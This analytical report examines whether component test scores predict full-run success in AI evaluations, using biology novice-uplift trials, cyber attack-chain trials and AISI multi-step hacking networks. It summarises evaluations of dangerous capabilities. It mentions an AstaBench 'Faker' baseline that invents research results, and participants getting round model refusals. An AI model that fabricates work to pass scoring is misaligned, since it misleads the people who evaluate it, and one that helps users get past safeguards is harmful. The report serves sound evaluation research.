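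Supplying correct body tracking alone made almost no difference, even though the tracking had failed in every trial. Other stages had failed too, and when every step is necessary, repairing one has no effect while another is still broken. To find out whether the tracking matters, an evaluator could supply correct results for every stage except that one.

### Gaps that multiplication already predicts

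A large difference between step scores and task scores isn't necessarily a mismatch. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 hospital administration tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment or appealing against a rejected claim. In one setup, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of the subtasks but only 51.9% of the tasks.

The benchmark has 1,698 subtasks, or about 12.6 per task. If subtasks failed independently, the agent would complete about 25% of tasks, or slightly more because the tasks vary in length. It completed about twice that many, which is close to the rate expected from independent failures if each task had only six subtasks (0.897⁶ is 0.52).

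Its failures must have clustered. It missed about 175 subtasks across 65 failed tasks, an average of 2.7 per failed task. If the failures had been independent, about 100 tasks would have failed, with an average of 1.7 missed subtasks each.

Clustering can even reverse the ranking of two models. When each model used its developer's own computer-use software, GPT-5.4 completed more subtasks than Opus 4.6 (82.8% against 78.4%) but fewer whole tasks (26.7% against 36.3%). Multiplying the subtask rates would have predicted about 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Opus 4.6.

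Nigam Shah, a co-author of the study, calls the difference between 82.8% and 36.3% "a huge gap" in Stanford Medicine's *the 1 trillion problem ai still cant yet solve* (2026), though the two figures come from different agents. But someone who had first multiplied the component success rates would have expected the agents to finish fewer tasks than they did.

We can't tell from these results how much worse agents perform when they have to join the steps together. Bedi and colleagues scored the subtasks during the full task, so an agent that forgot a patient's details halfway through would already have failed the subtasks that depended on them. Their review of the records suggests that joining the steps did hurt performance. Agents often failed to write down information they would need later, rarely went back for it, and avoided downloading and uploading files even when the task required it.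 They might therefore have scored above 89.7% if each subtask had been tested in isolation.

The setup also affected the results. With the same guidance, Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of tasks when it worked from screenshots and 51.9% when it got a structured text description of each page. Measuring subtasks in one setup and full tasks in the other would therefore produce a large mismatch unrelated to composition.

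Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, report an even wider gap on AI research projects, which typically had 10 to 15 required steps. The best agents completed about 70% of the steps, but none completed more than 5% of the projects in the standard set or 3% in the harder one. They explain this by multiplication, since a 70% chance of completing each of 10 steps gives about a 3% chance of completing all of them (0.7¹⁰). This fits the results without assuming any extra difficulty in combining steps, beyond whatever already affected the step scores, which again come from the full project. But the harder test set has only 40 projects, so 3% means one completed project, which is also compatible with a true rate of 10%.

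The step scores may also be too high. Bragg and colleagues included a baseline called Faker, which invents a report, code and results without doing any research. It still scored 39.2% on the steps of the standard projects and 25.4% on the harder ones. If the scorer passes every step an agent really does and 39.2% of the steps it doesn't, the highest score on the standard projects, 70.5%, would mean that the agent really did about 51% of the steps. Faker completed no whole projects, but this is weak evidence that the scoring is sound, because if each step independently had a 39% chance of passing, the chance of passing ten in a row would be about 1 in 12,000.

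Newer results give a better test of the multiplication. The developers of the research agent Qiushi Engine ran it on the 40 harder projects. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it completed 82.1% of the steps and 4 of the 40 projects. Projects averaged 12.7 steps, so if each step succeeded independently, the agent would complete about 8% of projects, close to the observed 10%.

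Even this agreement could result from errors that cancel out. Li and colleagues describe failures that cluster. If the agent can't obtain a required model, it also fails the steps for using that model, measuring its performance and comparing it with others. Clustering raises the number of projects completed for a given average step score. But some kinds of step were also much harder than others, which lowers that number. In 16 of the 40 projects, for example, the agent missed a requirement for repeated experiments or statistical tests.

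The average score is misleading when steps have different success rates. If ten steps each succeed 70% of the time, their product, which is the predicted success rate for a full run, is 2.8%. If five succeed 95% of the time and the other five 45%, the average is still 70%, but the product is 1.4%. An evaluator who has a separate rate for each kind of step should multiply those rates instead of using the average.

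### Turning a diagnosis into a component test

Adding a component test is simplest when the battery left out a step. In the software-repair example, the evaluator could test discovery separately by asking agents only for an input that triggers a crash. Multiplying Opus 4.5's discovery and patch-only rates gives 0.249 × 0.823 = 20.5%, close to the 19.2% it achieved on the whole job. But that discovery rate comes from the same full runs, so the agreement only confirms that patching worked about as well as expected. A real check would use discovery tests and full runs on new software.

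Performance lost when stages are combined is harder to measure with a component test. An evaluator could test how well an agent copes with inherited errors by asking it to translate another system's flawed transcription. For the hospital tasks, they could test whether the agent can copy a number from one system, work through thirty unrelated screens, and then enter the number in another. The fly agents became less careful over a long job, and that probably wouldn't show up in any test short enough to count as a component. Running two or three neighbouring stages together might reveal some of it, and would cost less than a full run.

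If the scoring or the elicitation appears to have caused the mismatch, the evaluator should fix the scoring or raise the elicitation budget instead of adding a new component test, and then measure the mismatch again.

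## Predictions from benchmarks tested in trials with people

In biology, evaluators worry mainly about what a person could do with an AI model's help. Most available component tests measure how well the model answers questions by itself, like the troubleshooting questions on which o3 beat most virologists. *ABC-Bench* (2026) adds tasks that require writing software and using tools, and leading models match or exceed experts on those too. But neither kind of test measures how often a novice would succeed at any step of a pathway. To predict that, evaluators have to judge how much of the model's knowledge the novice would get from it, and how much of the work depends on knowledge.

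Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied how much models help novices when all the work happens on a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, as the 95% interval they give (2.63 to 6.87) is for one.

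With AI, the novices beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but they often did worse than the models alone. On one molecular biology test, which involved no lab work, AI alone scored 49% and novices using AI scored about half that, 25%.

AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. They also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, so it's hard to conclude much from this exception.

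### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models of the same generation. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in 39 sessions of four hours each. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could try again as often as they liked. The staff who scored the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

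All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before the organisers randomly split them into two groups. One group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other group had internet access with all AI tools blocked, and could read discussion forums but not post on them.

Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with anything from AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about two and a half.

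The results were more favourable to AI on the earlier steps of the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks, including a pipetting warm-up and a measurement exercise outside the core three, estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That would be a modest effect, and the data are also consistent with no effect.

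### What the organisers and forecasters had expected

Before the trial, the organisers had to estimate the rate of full success to decide how many people to recruit. They assumed a success rate for each task and combined the rates, so their estimate was a component-based prediction.

| | Internet only, assumed | Internet only, observed | With AI, assumed | With AI, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
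| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The composition rule allowed for a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production. This correlation raised both predictions above the 13% and 31% that multiplying the assumed rates would have given.

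The error seems to have come from the organisers' estimates for individual tasks, not from the rule. They were roughly right about cell culture without AI and too pessimistic about it with AI, but their rates for the other two tasks were 3 to 5.5 times too high. Nobody had measured those rates on a large group of novices. In a case like this, a full run mostly reveals errors in the component scores that the evaluator could have found by testing the components properly.

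In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a separate set of predictions from 77 people, whom they asked to forecast the result before it was known. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
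| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, and their order held in only a little over three quarters of random resamples, so the order isn't strong evidence that superforecasters predict laboratory trials better than virologists do.

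It also depends on what one wants to predict. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their medians imply that AI would raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that success would double. Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimates that AI multiplied success on the three core tasks by 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35). If that estimate is about right, the virologists were close on AI's effect, though with 17 virologists this could easily be luck.

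The overall median was about 5 percentage points too high for people without AI and 22 points too high for people with it, so subtracting the same amount from both predictions would have left the predicted uplift at 15 points.

### How much the result changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more.

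Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of this size seems reasonable, because the trial covered one kind of project in one kind of laboratory, and much of the risk of an outbreak has nothing to do with novices using chatbots.

Forecasters did think a different result would matter. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of people succeeded in the laboratory with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would roughly double, to 0.7%. But they didn't expect such a result. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

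The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. That is surprisingly close agreement, since 4 successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 13%, even before allowing for better models. Forecasters had seen the result and one another's answers, which may have brought their forecasts closer together than the evidence warranted.

### Multiplying the rates for single tasks

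The trial can also be used to check the multiplication rule with measured rates instead of assumed ones. Hong and colleagues did not make the calculation below. Their table of outcomes gives the difference and the ratio between the two groups' pass rates for each task, and together with the group sizes these determine how many people passed. For example, the AI group's pass rate for molecular cloning was 2.8 percentage points lower than the other group's and 0.846 times as high, which is only possible if 12 of 77 people passed in the AI group and 14 of 76 in the other. These counts match the percentages that Active Site published.

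| | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed cell culture | 53 | 42 |
| Passed molecular cloning | 12 | 14 |
| Passed virus production | 14 | 9 |
| Expected to pass all three, multiplying all the rates | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected, multiplying only cloning and virus production | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Passed all three | 4 | 5 |

The products of the three rates are too low, and they also get the direction of the AI effect wrong. They imply that AI would make full success about 1.6 times as likely, but the observed rate was lower with AI.

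Cell culture was a prerequisite for virus production, so the prediction counted it twice, but this explains only part of the shortfall. Leaving cell culture out raises the expected numbers to 2.2 and 1.7, still about half the observed numbers or less.

The rest comes from an overlap between the people who passed cloning and those who produced the virus. Without AI, 5 of the 9 people who produced the virus also passed cloning, compared with 9 of the other 67. With AI, the figures were 4 of 14 and 8 of 63. If success on the two tasks had been unrelated, nine or more people across the two groups would have passed both in only about 0.4% of such trials. So the overlap is probably not due to chance, even though only nine people passed both.

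Attendance appears to explain little of the result. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and people can't complete tasks while absent, but excluding them raises the expected numbers only to 2.4 and 2.0.

Persistent differences in skill are a better candidate. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had almost twice the odds of passing the cell culture task, while earlier biology experience made no detectable difference. A similar skill presumably helped with cloning and virus production, though too few people passed those tasks to check.

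The multiplication rule can also mispredict uplift if AI changes who succeeds. If AI mainly helps less skilled people pass one task each, the single-task rates and their product would rise, but hardly any more people would pass all three. The smaller overlap in the AI group is consistent with this explanation, but also with chance. If one more person had finished all three tasks with AI and one fewer without it, the rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and the effect would have been in the direction the multiplication rule predicted.

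Active Site explains the low rate of full success as the product of the probabilities for each task. This is true of conditional probabilities, but not of the separate success rates that Active Site reports.

### Why the benchmarks promised more

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between the benchmark results and the laboratory results. Benchmark questions come from experts and use expert language, so they don't test whether a novice could ask the right question or spot a wrong answer. Some of the laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

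Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, and their review suggests that the models often gave bad advice. They reconstructed what the AI group did on the cloning task. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, working entirely on a computer. The original records counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people had a workable plan in their final attempt.

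Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with the 21% that the original records suggest, so the bench work was probably less of an obstacle than it first seemed. The 29 may have been more capable than average, though, so 41% could be too high for everyone else. Milestones can also mislead, because a participant could reach "requested the right materials" by requesting a bit of everything, without knowing what to do.

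The gap therefore seems to come more from a poor match between the benchmarks and the pathway than from a loss that appears only in a laboratory. An evaluator could have tested the planning step on a computer, using the sort of vague questions that novices ask, and might have predicted much of the cloning result.

Some participants also made little use of the models. Total use per participant ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model work out why an experiment had failed. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, thinks the trial could therefore understate how much the models would help more practised users. He also points out that other people may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

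But the trial doesn't show that more use would have helped. Neither the amount of text nor the number of images predicted success at cell culture. This is weak evidence, because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. A future trial could test this by randomly assigning some participants to longer training.

### What the trial could not measure

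The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect on full success because the organisers had planned for much higher completion rates. At the rate they saw in the internet-only group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Even if AI had doubled the odds, the result would probably not have been statistically significant.

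It also left out most of what could go wrong between tasks. The organisers supplied the DNA needed to produce the virus, so participants didn't use what they had made in the cloning task, and a flaw in one task could not spoil the next. The organisers also provided the laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some of the work, especially the cloning.

More people passed all three tasks than multiplying the separate pass rates predicted, but the same might not happen in a project that joins the tasks together. The added difficulty of combining them would make success less likely, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

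### A cyber trial with joined steps

RAND's trial of hacking skills came closer to a full run. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack on a practice system. Half of the participants could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The UK's AISI commissioned the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

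Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provided very little evidence about uplift. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Most estimates for complete chains were not statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but that difference could also be due to chance.

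AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, more than it improved their work throughout. An evaluator using a component battery can easily miss the effect of encouragement, because setting each step as a separate exercise removes the chance to give up partway through the chain.

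When AI helps more with some steps than others, it is also risky to predict success on a whole chain from a few of its steps. Suppose people pass each of four steps half the time unaided, and AI raises the pass rate on the first to 80% but does nothing for the others. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four rises from 6% to 10%. An evaluator who tested only the first step and assumed the same gain on the others would predict 41%.

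Pass rates on the later questions can understate how much AI helps, though, because AI also brings weaker participants to those questions. Suppose 40 of 100 novices pass the first question without AI, and 20 of those pass the second. With AI, 20 more novices pass the first question, and 5 of those 20 pass the second. The pass rate on the second question falls from 50% (20 of 40) to 42% (25 of 60), although nobody did worse.

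Safeguards, which the laboratory trial had switched off, also held people back. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The results therefore apply to people who use public models and have little skill at getting round refusals, and might not hold for a determined attacker.

### A small pilot at Los Alamos

A trial can also have participants carry out the steps in sequence in a laboratory, as a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory did. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The work took three days, and each day's work depended on the previous day's. Five participants could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could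 use only the internet.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Finished on the first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With AI | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Internet only | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

Only people who passed one day went on to the next, so these daily rates are conditional. Their products, 60% and 20%, must equal the completion rates by the chain rule. The pilot is useful for finding where people failed, mostly on the second day, but it can't test whether measuring each day separately would have predicted the completion rates.

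The difference between three people and one is also very weak evidence of uplift. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to finish anyway, three or more of them would be in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff offered help to anyone who got stuck, which makes even the internet-only result hard to interpret. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. The paper reports three of five for the internet-only group, but its description of the attempts adds up to two.

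Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future trials let participants attempt each segment even if they failed the previous one. This would provide more evidence about each step but remove the effect of inherited errors. Organisers could get both kinds of evidence by letting participants carry their own work forward as long as they can, then giving those who fail a good sample to continue with. They would have to score separately any attempts that used a supplied sample.

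Organisers also want tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, since otherwise AI has little room to improve on the control group's results. RAND's harder chains show the opposite danger, that a task can be so difficult that nobody completes it even with AI. Organisers can't easily find the right difficulty without a pilot, and a task that suits one generation of models may be too easy for the next.

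### No repeat yet with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cites the 2025 trial for laboratory work and contrasts it with the larger gains that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial.

For cyber, the nearest equivalent is RAND's later test, in which Claude Code quickly solved the challenges that people with chatbots had been given eight hours to attempt. The test measured what the agent could do with a little human oversight, not how much it improved people's performance. But if a novice only has to install the agent and ask, the completion rates of people with chatbots are weak evidence of what novices can do now. RAND also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a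 target. Evaluators who don't reset the system between full runs could therefore credit a model with a success that depended on an earlier run.

Some indirect evidence suggests what a laboratory repeat might find. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants on the cloning task, and that the 2025 models handled poorly written questions much less well. If better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have passed cloning instead of 12. If a third of those had also produced the virus, as in the real trial, about 8 of the 77 would have completed all three tasks, or 11%.

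The 11% figure is rough. The extra people would probably have been less skilled at bench work than the 29 who had a workable plan, which would make it too high, but newer models might help with the bench work, which would make it too low. The figure is the same as the forecasters' median for 2030, and it assumes an improvement in only one step.

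## Whether a correction holds for the next model

Evaluators usually have a new model's component scores long before anyone has made full runs with it. They can apply a correction from an earlier model to those scores, but this assumes that the gap between predicted and observed success is about the same for both models. In cyber tests from 2026, applying an earlier correction would have worked in some cases and failed badly in others.

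### Why the gap might stay the same

Some errors come from the tests or the composition rule, so they affect every model. Multiplying the pass rates in the biology laboratory trial counted cell culture twice, and would have done so whichever AI models the participants used. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) notes that systematic differences between automated and human judgements can persist across models and prompts. The error from leaving out a step is more likely to change between models. If no component test covers the old kitchen measures in the cookbook project, the size of the error depends on how often the system converts them correctly, and a newer system might always do so, which would remove the error.

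Two models from different developers give some support for a stable gap between scores on isolated tasks and completion rates on full runs. On AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, gentic.news reports scores of 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview (slightly below the 73% that AISI published in April), 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network in 3 of 10 runs, about 39 percentage points below its score on the isolated tasks. Subtracting the same gap from the other two scores gives predicted completion rates of 33% for GPT-5.5 and 14% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs according to gentic.news, and 3 of 10 according to AISI's later account. GPT-5.4 completed none of its ten runs, which would happen about a fifth of the time if its true rate were 14%. These results are consistent with both predictions, but with only ten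 runs per model they are also consistent with many others.

The same approach works less well for open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 isolated tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in the 32-step network. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the isolated tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 in the network. A correction learned on Anthropic's models would therefore have overestimated how far both open-weight models would get in the network.

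GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence than the isolated tasks, because it has far fewer networks.

### Thirty-two steps

Suppose a pathway has 32 steps, and a model passes each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 0.95, the model completes the whole pathway 19% of the time. The completion rate rises to 52% at 0.98 and 72% at 0.99. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 therefore raises the completion rate by 20 percentage points, but on average it removes only one failure from 100 component tests.

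Now suppose the steps are harder to pass when a model has to join them. The first model scores 0.95 on isolated steps but passes only 0.93 of them in full runs, so it succeeds 10% of the time instead of 19%. There are at least two ways this could carry over to later models:

- Every model loses two percentage points per step, perhaps because the software sometimes loses a file.
- Every model fails 1.4 times as often as it does in isolation, perhaps because it makes more of its usual mistakes in a long task.

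For the first model these give the same result, since 1.4 × 5% is 7%. The table shows what would happen to its successors and what an evaluator would predict for them by applying the first model's correction.

| Isolated success per step | Uncorrected prediction | True rate, fixed loss per step | True rate, 1.4 times the failures | Predicted by subtraction | Predicted by log-odds correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
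| 0.95 | 19% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 27% | 40% | 43% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 72% | 38% | 64% | 63% | 54% |

If the loss per step is fixed, the gap grows from about 10 points for the first model to 35 points for the third, so subtracting 10 gives an answer 25 points too high. In the other case, subtraction does well, but only by luck. For a still better model, with an isolated rate of 0.999, the prediction would be 97% and the true rate 96%, but subtraction would give 87%.

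The log-odds correction predicts a rate between the two possible true rates for both successors, which is a modest argument for using it when nobody knows the cause of the gap. A per-step correction would be exactly right if the evaluator chose the right kind, but the wrong kind would predict 64% for the third model when the true rate was 38%, or the reverse.

The first model's overall success rate can't show which kind of correction is right, but its results on individual steps might. Joining the steps into a full run should lower success on hard and easy steps equally if the loss is fixed, and more on the hard steps if failures multiply. The evaluator can also wait for full runs of a second model.

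None of these corrections allows for a successor that is better at joining steps. Suppose the third model has a better memory, and joining the steps causes no extra failures. Its true rate is then 72%, and every correction in the table predicts too low a rate. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates in a safety evaluation, because a correction that was accurate for a model with a worse memory would make a more capable one look safer than it is.

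### A gap that changed sign

Irregular ran its isolated challenges and whole-attack scenarios on both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows a rough check of whether a correction would have carried over. The product of the isolated scores, used below, is only a stand-in for a proper component-based prediction. Irregular did not multiply the scores itself, and its three groups of challenges aren't the steps of the scenarios.

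| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network attack challenges | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Product of the three | 41% | 52% |
| Whole attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The product of the three scores was 14 percentage points too high for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7 points too low for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who used the error on GPT-5.6 Sol to correct the prediction for GPT-6 Astra would have predicted 38% by subtracting 14 points, 37% by shifting the log odds and 34% by scaling the product. Averaging the three scores instead of multiplying them doesn't help, since the corrected predictions then range from 30% to 37%.

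The choice of correction hardly mattered here, because all of them lowered the prediction and it needed to go up. This may be because the scenarios call for planning, adapting and recovering from failures, which the isolated challenges mostly don't measure. If GPT-6 Astra improved more at those than at the individual skills, the gap would shrink or reverse. The composition rule was probably wrong too. GPT-6 Astra passed 52% of the evasion challenges but 59% of the scenarios. If every scenario needed evasion of the same difficulty, that could happen only by chance, though chance variation may be considerable with 22 challenges and ten scenarios.

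The correlation between predictions and results can also change from one model to the next. Irregular tested models on real phones, databases and other systems, and grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones, 17% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones, so apart from the elite group, the predictions had almost no relation to its results. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, and again none of the elite group, so predicted difficulty was more informative about the newer model. The savings from prediction-powered inference depend on this correlation, and an evaluator can't assume that it will carry over to the next model.

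### AISI's networks from 2024 to 2026

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the longest published series of full runs, covering seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None completed all 32 steps of the first attack scenario, so the study compares the average number of steps completed. With 10 million tokens per run, this rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. In a second scenario, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

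Later models have finished both networks, and a harder one.

| Model | Network | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 32-step, 10 million tokens | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32-step, 10 million tokens | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32-step, 100 million tokens | 16 steps on average, 0 of 10 completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 32-step, 100 million tokens | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 completed |
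| GPT-5.5 | 32-step, 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 32-step, 100 million tokens | 6 of 10 completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Industrial | 3 of 10 completed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None completed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were getting through nearly all of the 32-step network, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is therefore poor evidence of how it would do on a weakly defended network, and a correction estimated on one of these networks might be badly wrong on the other.

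AISI takes the results from two checkpoints of Mythos Preview as a sign that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. But one checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10, and that difference is not statistically significant by itself. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37, which is the probability that chance alone would divide nine successes at least this unevenly between two sets of ten runs. AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

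The industrial network adds to the evidence, since the earlier checkpoint never completed it. If AISI gave that checkpoint ten attempts there as well, the totals are 3 of 20 for the earlier checkpoint and 9 of 20 for the newer one, and the p-value falls to about 0.08. AISI reports that the earlier checkpoint got stuck on the network's ordinary IT sections in April, so its failure had less to do with industrial equipment than the network's name suggests.

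Small numbers of runs also make it hard to show that a correction does carry over. With ten runs of each model and success rates of 30% and 60%, the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of about 21 points. A correction could change by 40 points without the change being statistically significant, so finding no significant change is poor evidence that the correction has held.

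Zero Energy is a much clearer case. In a single generation, OpenAI's models went from no successes to success in every finished run. Irregular's isolated scores rose by 1 to 15 points over roughly the same period. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

The number of successes did not change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but the median successful run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median cost fell from $429 to $168. When both models are at the ceiling, a correction to the success rate can seem to carry over perfectly, and an evaluator would need to record time or cost to notice that the newer model had improved.

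Models can also reach the maximum score on component tests. Mythos Preview passed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI removed a limit on tokens. A prediction based only on those six tasks would stay at 100% even if full-run results later improved, so the correction would change instead.

### When the earlier model never succeeds

An evaluator who has seen only failed full runs can't estimate a correction, only put a limit on it, and that limit isn't always useful. If the component-based prediction is 19% and ten full runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, so the prediction may not be too high.

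Thirty failures would rule out success rates above 9.5%, so the correct amount to subtract from this model's prediction would be between 10 and 19 percentage points. Subtracting that from a successor's prediction of 72% gives a range from 53% to 63%, which is narrow only because subtraction assumes that the gap stays fixed in percentage points. A log-odds correction could be arbitrarily large, because the earlier model's true rate might be one in a hundred or one in a million. It would put the same successor anywhere from almost zero to 54%.

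Milestones can help, since a model that reaches step 22 provides evidence about the first 22 steps, but they don't measure how hard the remaining steps are. The best run among AISI's first seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 hours of a 14-hour total, so by that measure the model was less than halfway. (AISI later raised its estimate for the whole network to 20 hours.) Someone who extrapolated from the average time per step would have been too optimistic about the remaining steps.

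Applying the milestone method to the later steps would be a better use of the earlier model, and could give a full-run estimate above zero if the transport assumption holds.

### Budgets, tools and cheating

Some changes in the gap come from how evaluators test the models. In AISI's first series, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The gain was roughly the same for each tenfold increase in tokens. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16. If it gained another six steps from the next tenfold increase, it would complete about 22 with a billion tokens, matching Mythos Preview's average with 100 million. On this rough calculation, moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview added about as many steps as a tenfold increase in the token budget.

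Even when the budget is fixed, its size affects how models compare. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, and that newer models gained disproportionately. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

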